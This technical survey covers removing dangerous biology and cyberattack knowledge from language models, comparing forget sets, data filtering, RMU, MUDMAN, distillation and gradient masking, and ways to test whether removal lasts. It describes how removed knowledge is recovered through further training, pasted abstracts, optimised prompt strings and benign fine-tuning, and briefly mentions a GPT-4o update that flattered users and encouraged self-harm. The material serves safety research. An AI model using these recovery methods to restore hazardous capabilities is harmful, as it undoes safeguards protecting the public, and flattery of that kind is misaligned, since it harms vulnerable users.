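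## Dangerous capabilities: defining what must go

A developer who wants a language model to be useless to someone making a biological weapon often has no list of what to remove. Nobody owns a capability, and the texts that taught it may be anywhere in the training data. By contrast, someone who wants their phone number deleted might be able to point to one web page, and a company that wants to remove a bias from its hiring model has the records the model learned from.

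Unlearning procedures still need a forget set, so researchers collect or write texts on the subject as a proxy, even if the model never trained on them. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest widening their definition of concept-level unlearning to allow for this. What the texts should describe depends on a threat model, an account of who might misuse the model, what they would want from it and what they could do without it.

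### How experts chose the material for WMDP

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Li and colleagues (2024) built the forget sets for WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues defined a threat model, chose the subfields and kinds of knowledge that mattered for it, looked for good databases in those subfields, and picked out the relevant texts.

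For biology, this produced 24,453 documents. The accompanying multiple-choice questions cover six topics, including bioterrorism, dual-use virology and viral vectors (viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes the questions as testing knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. One question asks which viral vector works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a doctor developing a gene therapy also needs to know. The questions stand in for more dangerous knowledge, and the documents for whatever the model learned it from. A public benchmark can hardly avoid such stand-ins, since questions about the most dangerous details would spread those details.

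Even these proxies were expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and evaluations. They also point out that factual questions don't measure biological risk directly, because helping with a real project may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, although each has four options. This flaw affects any threshold based on the questions. If an unlearned model scores 46%, we can't tell from the score alone whether it knows nothing and uses this trick, or knows the answers to 28% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest.

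O'Brien and colleagues dealt with the flaw in two ways. They discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For another selection of 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without presenting the options together.

### Letting a language model write the forget set

Zhu and colleagues wanted a method that works for any subject without experts. The developer supplies only a name, such as "biosecurity", and the language model GPT-4o-mini writes the texts:

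1. It lists 10 subfields.
2. For each subfield, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary-school pupils to doctoral students. That makes 800.
3. It writes five textbook-style chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 in total.
4. A program splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

They compared this textbook with WMDP's expert-chosen documents and with two simpler sets, one of relevant documents that GPT-4o-mini picked from two large text collections and one of key facts it listed about the subject. The table gives results for one removal method, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of the forget set. The two models tested have 7 and 8 billion weights. Figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25.

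| Forget set | Llama, WMDP biology | Llama, college medicine | Mistral, WMDP biology | Mistral, college medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 57.8 |
| Chosen by experts | 29.2 | 43.0 | 28.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated textbook | 37.7 | 59.9 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| Picked from text collections | 26.8 | 27.6 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Generated list of facts | 67.2 | 62.4 | 37.5 | 57.8 |

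Unlearning with the experts' documents removed most of Mistral's measured hazardous knowledge and lowered its medicine score by only one point, but it lowered Llama's medicine score by twenty. The generated textbook did more damage to Mistral than to Llama. The documents picked from text collections reduced both models to chance level in medicine. Each figure is an average over the three best settings, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large, and nobody could have predicted them by reading the forget sets.

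An average over general tests can hide a large loss in one subject. With the experts' documents as the forget set, Llama's results on three general tests fell by 6.2% on average, while its medicine score fell by almost a third. For cybersecurity, Zhu and colleagues also tried a forget set that other researchers had scraped from the web and filtered by length or keywords. Used with a different removal method, that set cut Mistral's score on school mathematics problems from 50.2% to 4.5%.

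A forget set for a capability doesn't have to come from the training data. When Zhu and colleagues made models forget the Harry Potter novels, a generated textbook consistently worked better as the forget set than excerpts from the books.

The method's weakness is that a subject name doesn't specify a threat model. "Biosecurity" covers quarantine rules and vaccine policy as well as ways of altering a virus, so a developer who supplies only that word leaves the balance between them to GPT-4o-mini. The method saves the work of collecting texts, but someone who knows the threat model still has to check what the texts cover.

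### A reference model trained without the material

For dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues built something close to the reference that Triantafillou and colleagues define, a model trained on D without B. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some models on all the data and others on filtered data.

The filter used key terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's 24,453 biology documents. The strict version removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final phase and kept many of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation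 used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the questions without visible options, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking did. The filtered models also substantially resisted learning the missing material during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas safeguards added after training typically fail within several hundred steps.

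O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run more. They expect attackers to find it harder to collect good texts than to pay for the computation. They reason that WMDP's fairly harmless documents took a lot of money and expertise to assemble, so a truly dangerous set may be harder, but they don't know how much an attacker would need.

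The experiment is strong evidence that leaving material out can keep specific knowledge out of a model, but it is partly circular because the filter terms, test questions and attack texts all come from WMDP. The results therefore cover only the biology that WMDP describes, and a model could pass while knowing dangerous things that the benchmark's designers didn't think of. The models were also weak, since the researchers stopped training them once they passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, four points above the score from always choosing the longest answer. A more capable model might work out more from the remaining documents.

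O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach models wrong answers. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP documents with false biology and added the result to the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the texts familiarised the models with the subject's concepts well enough to help them guess. If so, a rise in the score doesn't always mean that a model has learned the hazardous facts.

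### Facts that arrive with the prompt

A model can use a paper it was never trained on if a user pastes it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper from the WMDP documents. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt contained the abstract.

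Bogen and colleagues had described this problem in general terms. A user can put removed information back in through the prompt, and the output may then be the same as if nobody had removed anything. The filtered model is the reference here, so an unlearning method that matched it perfectly would produce a model that still answers the questions when the abstract is in the prompt.

Filtering could not stop models from using an abstract supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped, and models with both safeguards tended to answer wrongly even when given the abstract. But none of the models withstood an attacker who supplied the abstract and also trained them further.

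How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues remark that someone who can find a text with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model probably gives them little extra help. That is fair for questions that the abstract answers. Bogen and colleagues describe a more worrying user, who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but doesn't understand it, and asks the model to explain the difficult parts. Another user may lack only one harmless detail, such as a single chemical reaction. Testing these cases requires tasks that a person cannot complete with the document alone.

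O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this for models that users can reach only through the developer's servers. The developer can keep dual-use facts out of the weights and put them in a database that only trusted users may consult. A vaccine researcher would then get the model's full help without it also being available to anonymous users.

### Rebuilding an ability from harmless knowledge

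A prompt can restore a removed ability, but *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can also reconstruct it by combining things it still knows. The paper's examples include rebuilding an exploit, a way of taking advantage of a software flaw, from basic programming concepts.

A dangerous fact is hard to remove partly because a model may be able to infer it from useful ones. Suppose the dangerous fact C follows from the useful facts A and B. A developer can remove A or B, but then the model loses something useful. Weakening the model's reasoning in general would ruin it. The remaining option is to train the model to draw every conclusion of this kind except C, but that exception is likely to be fragile because the rule without it is much simpler. As models get better at combining facts, they can infer more from the knowledge that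 remains, so a forget set that was sufficient for one model may be too small for its successor.

Barez and colleagues rank removals by how easily someone can trace the knowledge to its source. The influence of particular training examples is the easiest to remove. Knowledge spread over many documents is harder, and knowledge whose danger depends on who uses it is harder still. Capabilities that arise when several basic skills combine are the hardest. These capabilities, like edge detection, have no well-defined B, so Triantafillou and colleagues' definition doesn't cover them.

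Removal can also damage defences. A model must recognise exploitable flaws to write secure code, and Barez and colleagues warn that deleting detailed knowledge of these flaws may leave the model unable to avoid similar ones in new code. Treating patients likewise requires much of the biology that a poisoner could use. Barez and colleagues conclude that privacy is the most viable application of unlearning because the task there is to remove specific data points.

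A recent commercial release suggests how large the effect can be. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The company then measured how many tasks several models solved in a test of exploiting real software flaws.

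| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the material | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |

Removing the cyberattack material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The new training raised the score by 57.2 points with the material and by 47.7 points without it, so about five-sixths of the gain didn't depend on it. Much of that training presumably also made the model better at programming, which is useful for attacks.

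These figures fit the dual-use argument, but they don't test it cleanly. On its Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that the company continued training a finished model, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data before training began. A coding model trained from scratch without material on cyberattacks might score well below 81%, even though it would still learn a great deal about how software works and fails.

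### Knowledge rare enough to separate

O'Brien and colleagues offer the best reply to the dual-use argument. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as particular scientific or engineering facts. It seems to work less well for tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can pick up these tendencies without the filtered texts because they require no precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic and harmful text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick.

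The reply is plausible because many facts don't follow from anything else. A model can learn which mutations appeared in a particular experiment only from a text that reports them, or by guessing. An experimental result is like the woman's phone number in this way, except that several papers may repeat the result. The dual-use argument applies to conclusions that a model can work out, which usually don't include rare experimental results.

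Hacking seems to depend less on what others have written down, because a model can run a program, try an attack and see whether it works. This may partly explain why the score fell so little for Moonshot and so far for O'Brien and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say so with confidence.

The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can control capabilities in general, while O'Brien and colleagues make a claim about narrow fields of knowledge. Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal co-authored both papers. A dangerous project often requires general skills as well as a few rare facts, so the most promising target for removal is a fact that is essential to the project, appears in few documents, and would be hard for the opponent to find elsewhere.

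### Writing the specification

When B can't be identified, or when a model trained without it could still do harm, the developer has to define success by what the finished model can and can't do. That takes a list of tasks that must fail, a list of nearby tasks that must still work, a threshold for each task, and a statement of the opponent's access. The requirements are

success on each forbidden task, under any attack that the opponent's access allows ≤ its limit

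success on each nearby task, in ordinary use ≥ its floor

Neither line refers to a forget set, so the specification applies equally to filtering, unlearning or any combination of the two. The examples below show how it might look for two models, with illustrative values for the tolerated losses.

| | Biology assistant on the developer's servers | Coding model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Must fail | Expert-written tasks on making viruses more dangerous | Exploiting real software flaws |
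| Limit | The score of a model that lacks the knowledge | The score of the best model already freely available |
| Must still work | College biology, medicine, questions on gene therapy | Ordinary programming, finding and repairing flaws |
| Floor | At most 2 points below the original on each | At most 2 points below the original on each |
| Opponent's access | Any prompt, including pasted papers | Any prompt or document, and further training |

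Whether a model passes can depend on the limit chosen. Moonshot's aim implies a limit relative to other open models. Measured against DeepSeek's 85.7%, the version trained with the cyberattack material fails and the released version passes. Measured against the predecessor's 33.3%, both fail by a wide margin. A relative limit makes sense when an attacker could download the rival model instead, but it rises whenever another company releases a more dangerous one. A developer who thinks existing models are already too dangerous needs a fixed limit.

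A model without the relevant knowledge could score 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so evaluators who use multiple-choice questions have to measure this baseline on the questions they actually use. One way is to show a model only the answer options. Scores also vary by chance. On 868 questions with four options, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 22% and 28%, so a limit of exactly 25% would reject about half of such models.

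The nearby tasks should come from the people who would miss the knowledge most, such as gene therapists or programmers who repair security flaws. Each task needs its own minimum score, because the Llama model that lost twenty points in medicine would have met a requirement that general performance fall by no more than 7%.

The tests a model must pass depend on what access an attacker has. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models pass when users can only ask questions but fail when users can paste in the relevant abstract. If the weights are public, the tests must also include further training, both alone and combined with pasted documents.

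Whoever writes the forbidden tasks should work from the threat model and avoid the documents used for the forget set or filter. Otherwise the tasks will have the same blind spots as the forget set or filter. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise the target several times as they discover new forms of the harmful ability. They compare this to reinforcement learning, where designers often have to correct a reward after the system finds an unexpected way to earn it.

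Sometimes no model can meet the specification. In the coding example, finding a flaw in order to repair it is much of the work of exploiting it, so a model may not be able to score low enough on exploiting flaws and high enough on repairing them. It is better to discover this before attempting a removal. The developer can then accept a weaker coding model, or keep the ability and control who uses it, but controlling access is no longer possible once the weights are public.

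## Dangerous capabilities: making and testing a removal that lasts

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company returned to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights were downloaded more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to explain why open-weight models are hard to manage. It adds that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard. A removal can therefore only increase the training and data needed to recover the capability, and the specification has to state how much should be needed.

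### The worst case as the objective

Let M be the finished model and R a reference model that never learned the dangerous material, such as one of those that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. An attacker may train either model further within a budget b, which can be a number of training steps, an amount of text or a sum of money. The removal lasts if

best forbidden score that any attack reaches from M within b ≤ best forbidden score that any attack reaches from R within b

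score of M on each useful task ≥ its floor

Suppose the budget is 1,000 steps and no attack gets R above 40% on the forbidden tasks. If even one of twenty attacks gets M to 60%, M fails. The condition allows some learning because a model that never knew the material can still be taught it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, similarly describe the developer's task as finding the unlearning method that minimises the accuracy of the best attack. They also explain why the comparison with R matters. Many researchers report only how much further training it takes for a removed capability to return. If it returns after 100 steps, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the model had kept the knowledge or whether any model would have learned it that fast.

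Under the privacy guarantee, a model may still do anything the retrained model can do, and there is no limit on what it may learn from later training. The woman with the phone number doesn't need a stronger guarantee, because a stranger who trains her number back into the model must already have it.

The objectives of privacy deletion and harm removal overlap somewhat. The inequalities of (ε,δ)-unlearning hold for every set of possible models, including the set of models that could explain how to make a toxin after 100 more training steps. A model with a valid certificate therefore relearns about as easily as a model retrained without the deleted data. But nobody has certified a large language model, and a method that only imitates a retrained model's outputs doesn't provide this guarantee about relearning.

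### Distorting internal representations

The best-known method for removing dangerous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP in 2024. As a language model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its representation. RMU picks a random direction u and trains the model to reduce this sum:

average of ‖m(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set + α · (average of ‖m(t) − m₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set)

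Here m(t) is the representation in the model being changed, m₀(t) is the one in the original model, c sets the size of the distortion, and α sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. If representations had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, RMU would push the representation of every token in every dangerous text towards (6, 8). The later layers would then receive the same meaningless signal whether the text was about a virus or a toxin.

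Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a test in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Very little further training brought it back to 62.4%. The model would therefore have failed the worst-case test at almost any budget, even though it would have passed a test on the day of its release.

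RMU is still a serious option when nobody can change the weights. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods and found that, before any attack, RMU best balanced removing knowledge with keeping the model useful.

The same method doesn't suit every unwanted behaviour. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to remove dangerous knowledge and toxic language from four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For dangerous knowledge, they modified RMU so that it compares only the directions of representations and adjusts α during training. When they used the same kind of objective on toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2–3%.

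They then measured where the models represent toxicity. At several layers they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text, which gives a "toxicity direction" dᵢ for each layer i. In the Llama model, the directions in most pairs of layers were more than 60 degrees apart, so blocking one direction in one layer leaves the others. Their second objective therefore works on nine layers at once:

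sum over the layers i of (mᵢ · dᵢ)²

A layer's term is zero when the representation of a toxic text is at right angles to that layer's toxicity direction. Toxicity fell by 6–24% with this objective.

The results for knowledge were mixed. The score in the table is the amount of removal multiplied by the general knowledge the model kept, with both corrected for guessing. An untouched model already scores almost 0.3.

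| Model | Original | RMU | Modified RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The zero for Llama presumably means its general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. RMU itself made almost no difference in three of the four models. Atil and colleagues measured the models right after unlearning, so the gains may not survive further training. Their evidence still supports the narrower claim that developers should not expect a method designed to remove facts to work on a way of speaking.

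### Training against a simulated attacker

If the danger is that somebody will retrain the model, the developer can rehearse that during unlearning. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, do so as follows:

1. Copy the model and train the copy on the forget set, as an attacker would.
2. Work out which changes to the copy's weights would make it worse at the forget set.
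3. Scale these changes to a fixed overall size, because they otherwise shrink as unlearning proceeds.
4. Discard every change that would also harm performance on the retain set.
5. Apply the remaining changes to the original model, then repeat, making a fresh copy from time to time.

The method needs the copy because ordinary unlearning may only switch off the parts of the network that hold the knowledge. Training can't erase inactive parts because they don't affect the output. Sondej and colleagues suggest that the simulated attack switches these parts back on so that the method can find them.

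The fourth step compares two gradients for each weight, g_u for unlearning and g_r for the retain set:

change = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, otherwise 0

If the unlearning gradient for three weights is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and the retain gradient is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the method uses (0.4, 0, 0.1). Most earlier methods make all the changes and then try to repair the damage.

In tests on models with 14 million to 1 billion weights, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. The fourth step accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers removed TAR's opening stage to make the comparison cleaner, so the full version of TAR might have come closer.

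A more serious doubt is that they chose each method's settings through hundreds of trials that all ended with the same course of relearning, so the settings are the ones that best withstand that particular attack. A real attacker can try other attacks, and the worst-case objective is scored on whichever works best. Casper and colleagues report that the designers of such defences often find resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while independent testers have found that the best defences last for only several hundred steps. Deeb and Roger tested one defence designed to resist retraining and recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model.

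*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a similar approach that needs less compute. The developer looks for the small change to the weights that would restore the most knowledge, instead of training a whole attacker, and unlearns in a way that makes even this change ineffective. This guards against small changes, but an attacker with a large budget can make big ones.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

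In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separates what a model does from what it could easily learn to do. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on only the English. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two agreed almost perfectly.

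The bilingual model's outputs suggested it had completely forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model did. A third network, trained from random weights to imitate the same reference model, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. An arithmetic experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

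This is the clearest evidence that matching a clean model's outputs is the wrong target for a dangerous capability. It also suggests a remedy, which is to suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method and then train a fresh network, the student, to imitate the suppressed model. The student learns only what shows in its teacher's outputs. Training a student this way made relearning much slower in most tests, but the result depends on the teacher. On arithmetic, the model suppressed with RMU solved only 62% of the problems it was meant to keep solving and still solved 6.8% of the forbidden ones, and its student was less resistant to relearning than the other students.

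Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model. They call this version UNDO:

starting weight = (1 − α) · suppressed weight + α · β · random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and noise of 0.30 give 0.218. A higher α destroys more of the old network, which makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. To measure the benefit, the researchers placed each model on a scale between two others after the same relearning:

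robustness = (score of UNDO − score of plain unlearning) / (score of filtered model − score of plain unlearning)

If relearning takes the model that was only unlearned to 80%, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%, UNDO's robustness is 0.75. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

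Results on real dangerous knowledge are weaker. In a model with 2 billion weights, tested on the WMDP questions, UNDO again slowed relearning, but the model's general knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that more training would make these results as strong as the earlier ones. Many companies already train smaller models to imitate larger ones to save money, and for them unlearning beforehand would add little cost.

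### Keeping the knowledge in weights that can be deleted

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, decide where the model will store the dangerous knowledge before training starts. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of the network for it. What happens during training depends on how a classifier has labelled the text:

- Text labelled as dangerous passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
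- Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole network in the normal way.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. REM, which Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues designed for wrong labels and triggers, uses the same idea but adds the spare units after training.

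Mislabelled documents do less harm here than in filtering. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, an unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model on English and Spanish stories and then removing its Spanish. When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, a leak of about 0.7%. A filter that misses the same text lets all of it through. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest in this comparison had only 64 million weights.

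For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then trained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on the whole encyclopedia.

| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens used (millions) |
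|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

The encyclopedia contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The SGTM model thus needed two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained, and the RMU model less than a tenth. SGTM and the filters seem to have kept most of the knowledge out, while RMU mainly blocked access to it.

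The difference between SGTM and the weak filter is only 25 steps, or less than 8%, which is too small to mean much. All the reported counts are multiples of 25, so the difference may be a single measuring interval. The SGTM model was also slightly worse at general subjects, as if it had received 5% less training, and it may relearn more slowly for that reason alone. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the difference disappeared in the later stages of relearning.

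SGTM does better against the strict filter. Relearning the removed knowledge took the same amount of training for both, but SGTM kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. So if R is the strictly filtered model, SGTM meets the worst-case objective on one measure, the training needed to relearn.

However, the evaluation measured how well the models predict text, and the models were too small to test on dangerous tasks. Shilov and colleagues also expect that SGTM models could use a dangerous document pasted into the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could. Like SISA, SGTM cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained. But a developer who plans ahead can get two models from a single training run, a full version for vetted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else.

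### Telling removed knowledge from hidden knowledge

The comparison with R requires a reference model, which few developers can afford to train. Deeb and Roger found a way to look for hidden knowledge without one. They start from a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The information is gone if

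I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which is zero when the unlearned weights would have been just as likely if the answer had been different.

Nobody can calculate this for a language model, so they estimate it. They make the model unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, train it again on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did. If the model nevertheless improves on the facts it hasn't seen again, it must have kept them. The result is

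recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after this training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

They tested three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama model: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events and a selection of WMDP questions. Even unlearning strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge often failed to remove the facts.

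The researchers also taught the model invented names with random birth years and then made it unlearn them. They corrected this experiment after a reviewer noticed that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. In the corrected version, removal largely held for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, with recovery rates below 35%. Guessing among four options gives at least 25%, so little of the information can have remained. The recovery rate for RMU was still high.

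This matters for TOFU and every other benchmark that first teaches a model invented facts. Such facts may be much easier to remove than what a model learned in its original training, so a method can do well on TOFU and still fail to remove real biological knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that late training changes a network only superficially. However, they had only one dataset of facts taught late, and those facts were also random, so it is not certain which property explains the result.

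A low recovery rate on their test doesn't prove removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different place, so that relearning some facts would not bring back the rest. The test also requires unrelated facts. A skill such as programming doesn't divide into unrelated facts, so a developer still needs a reference model to test whether hacking ability has been removed.

### When harmless training brings knowledge back

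A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own business may unintentionally restore forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends more on the form of the sentences in the new data than on whether they concern the forgotten subject. Researchers had previously assumed that the subject mattered most.

They used TOFU's fictitious authors and made a Llama model forget some authors' full names. Then they trained it on one of two harmless sets. One contained other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the names of different authors, in wording much like that of the forgotten questions. To measure likeness, they counted the single-letter edits that turn one sentence into another:

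similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

On this measure, "cat" and "cut" have a similarity of 0.67. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for the other facts about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about different authors brought names back within a few updates, while training on the other facts about the same authors brought back none, however long it continued.

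This happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrase "The full name of the author is", which appears in many answers, and had affected the names themselves less. Any training that restores the phrase therefore brings back the names. To prevent this, Yoon, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. With this change, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps, and the model kept more of its knowledge about other authors.

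The earlier finding about subject matter arose partly because the data closest to the forgotten subject also got more training steps. With equal steps, data only loosely related to WMDP's subjects restored almost as much of the removed knowledge as closely related data did. A provider that lets customers train its models can't prevent this recovery by screening their data for dangerous topics. The facts in the names experiment had been taught recently and may behave differently from older knowledge. Even so, developers should retest a model after harmless training as well as after a simulated attack, since this takes little extra effort.

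Fan and colleagues confirm that training a model on the forgotten subject and training it on unrelated tasks are different tests of a removal. Methods in the gradient ascent family generally withstood training on the forgotten subject better than RMU did, but RMU could hold up better after training on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics.

### Tests that teach the answers

A recovered score can also overstate what the model had kept. Feng and colleagues took a model released before TOFU existed and trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered, so the questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option. If a tester trains an unlearned model on such questions and its score rises, some of the rise may come from learning these patterns.

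Prompts can cause the same problem. In some tests, researchers search for a string of text that brings out hidden knowledge when placed before every question. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, and 1,430 bits are enough to specify the answers to 55% of WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions. They then optimised a string with the help of a model that had memorised the answers, and this string raised another model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

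That experiment doesn't quite prove the point, because the other model had not unlearned anything and the string may only have helped it use what it knew. But a tester who sees only the higher score can't tell which explanation is right. That is reason enough to follow their advice and put as little new information as possible into the model during a test. Running the same test on a model that never had the knowledge shows how much can be learned from the test itself. Deeb and Roger did this with their random birthdays, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2%.

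Feng and colleagues also recommend testing models on the kinds of task people will use them for. Multiple-choice scores can hide both remaining knowledge and serious damage. Fan and colleagues used RMU and negative preference optimisation to make two unlearned versions of a Llama model, which scored 27% and 28% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. When the models had to answer in their own words, 16% of the RMU version's answers still contained the correct information, compared with 70% before unlearning. The other version got only 2% right, but largely because it had lost the ability to write. One of its answers was a meaningless string repeated several times.

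### How large the budget should be

Researchers have not agreed on a worst-case test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading model with public weights, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile retraining before release. Most research covers only further training, although people can also alter a model by merging it with another or deleting parts of it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, warns that developers may trust unlearning too much because no evaluation covers every way of recovering knowledge, and recommends independent audits.

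O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood thousands of training steps, but Casper and colleagues note that even this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

They are also unsure how much a shortage of suitable text would hold attackers back. The budget should therefore specify the amount and quality of the attacker's text, as well as the number of steps. If an attacker with that budget can teach the reference model the forbidden tasks, M can pass the test and still be too dangerous to publish.
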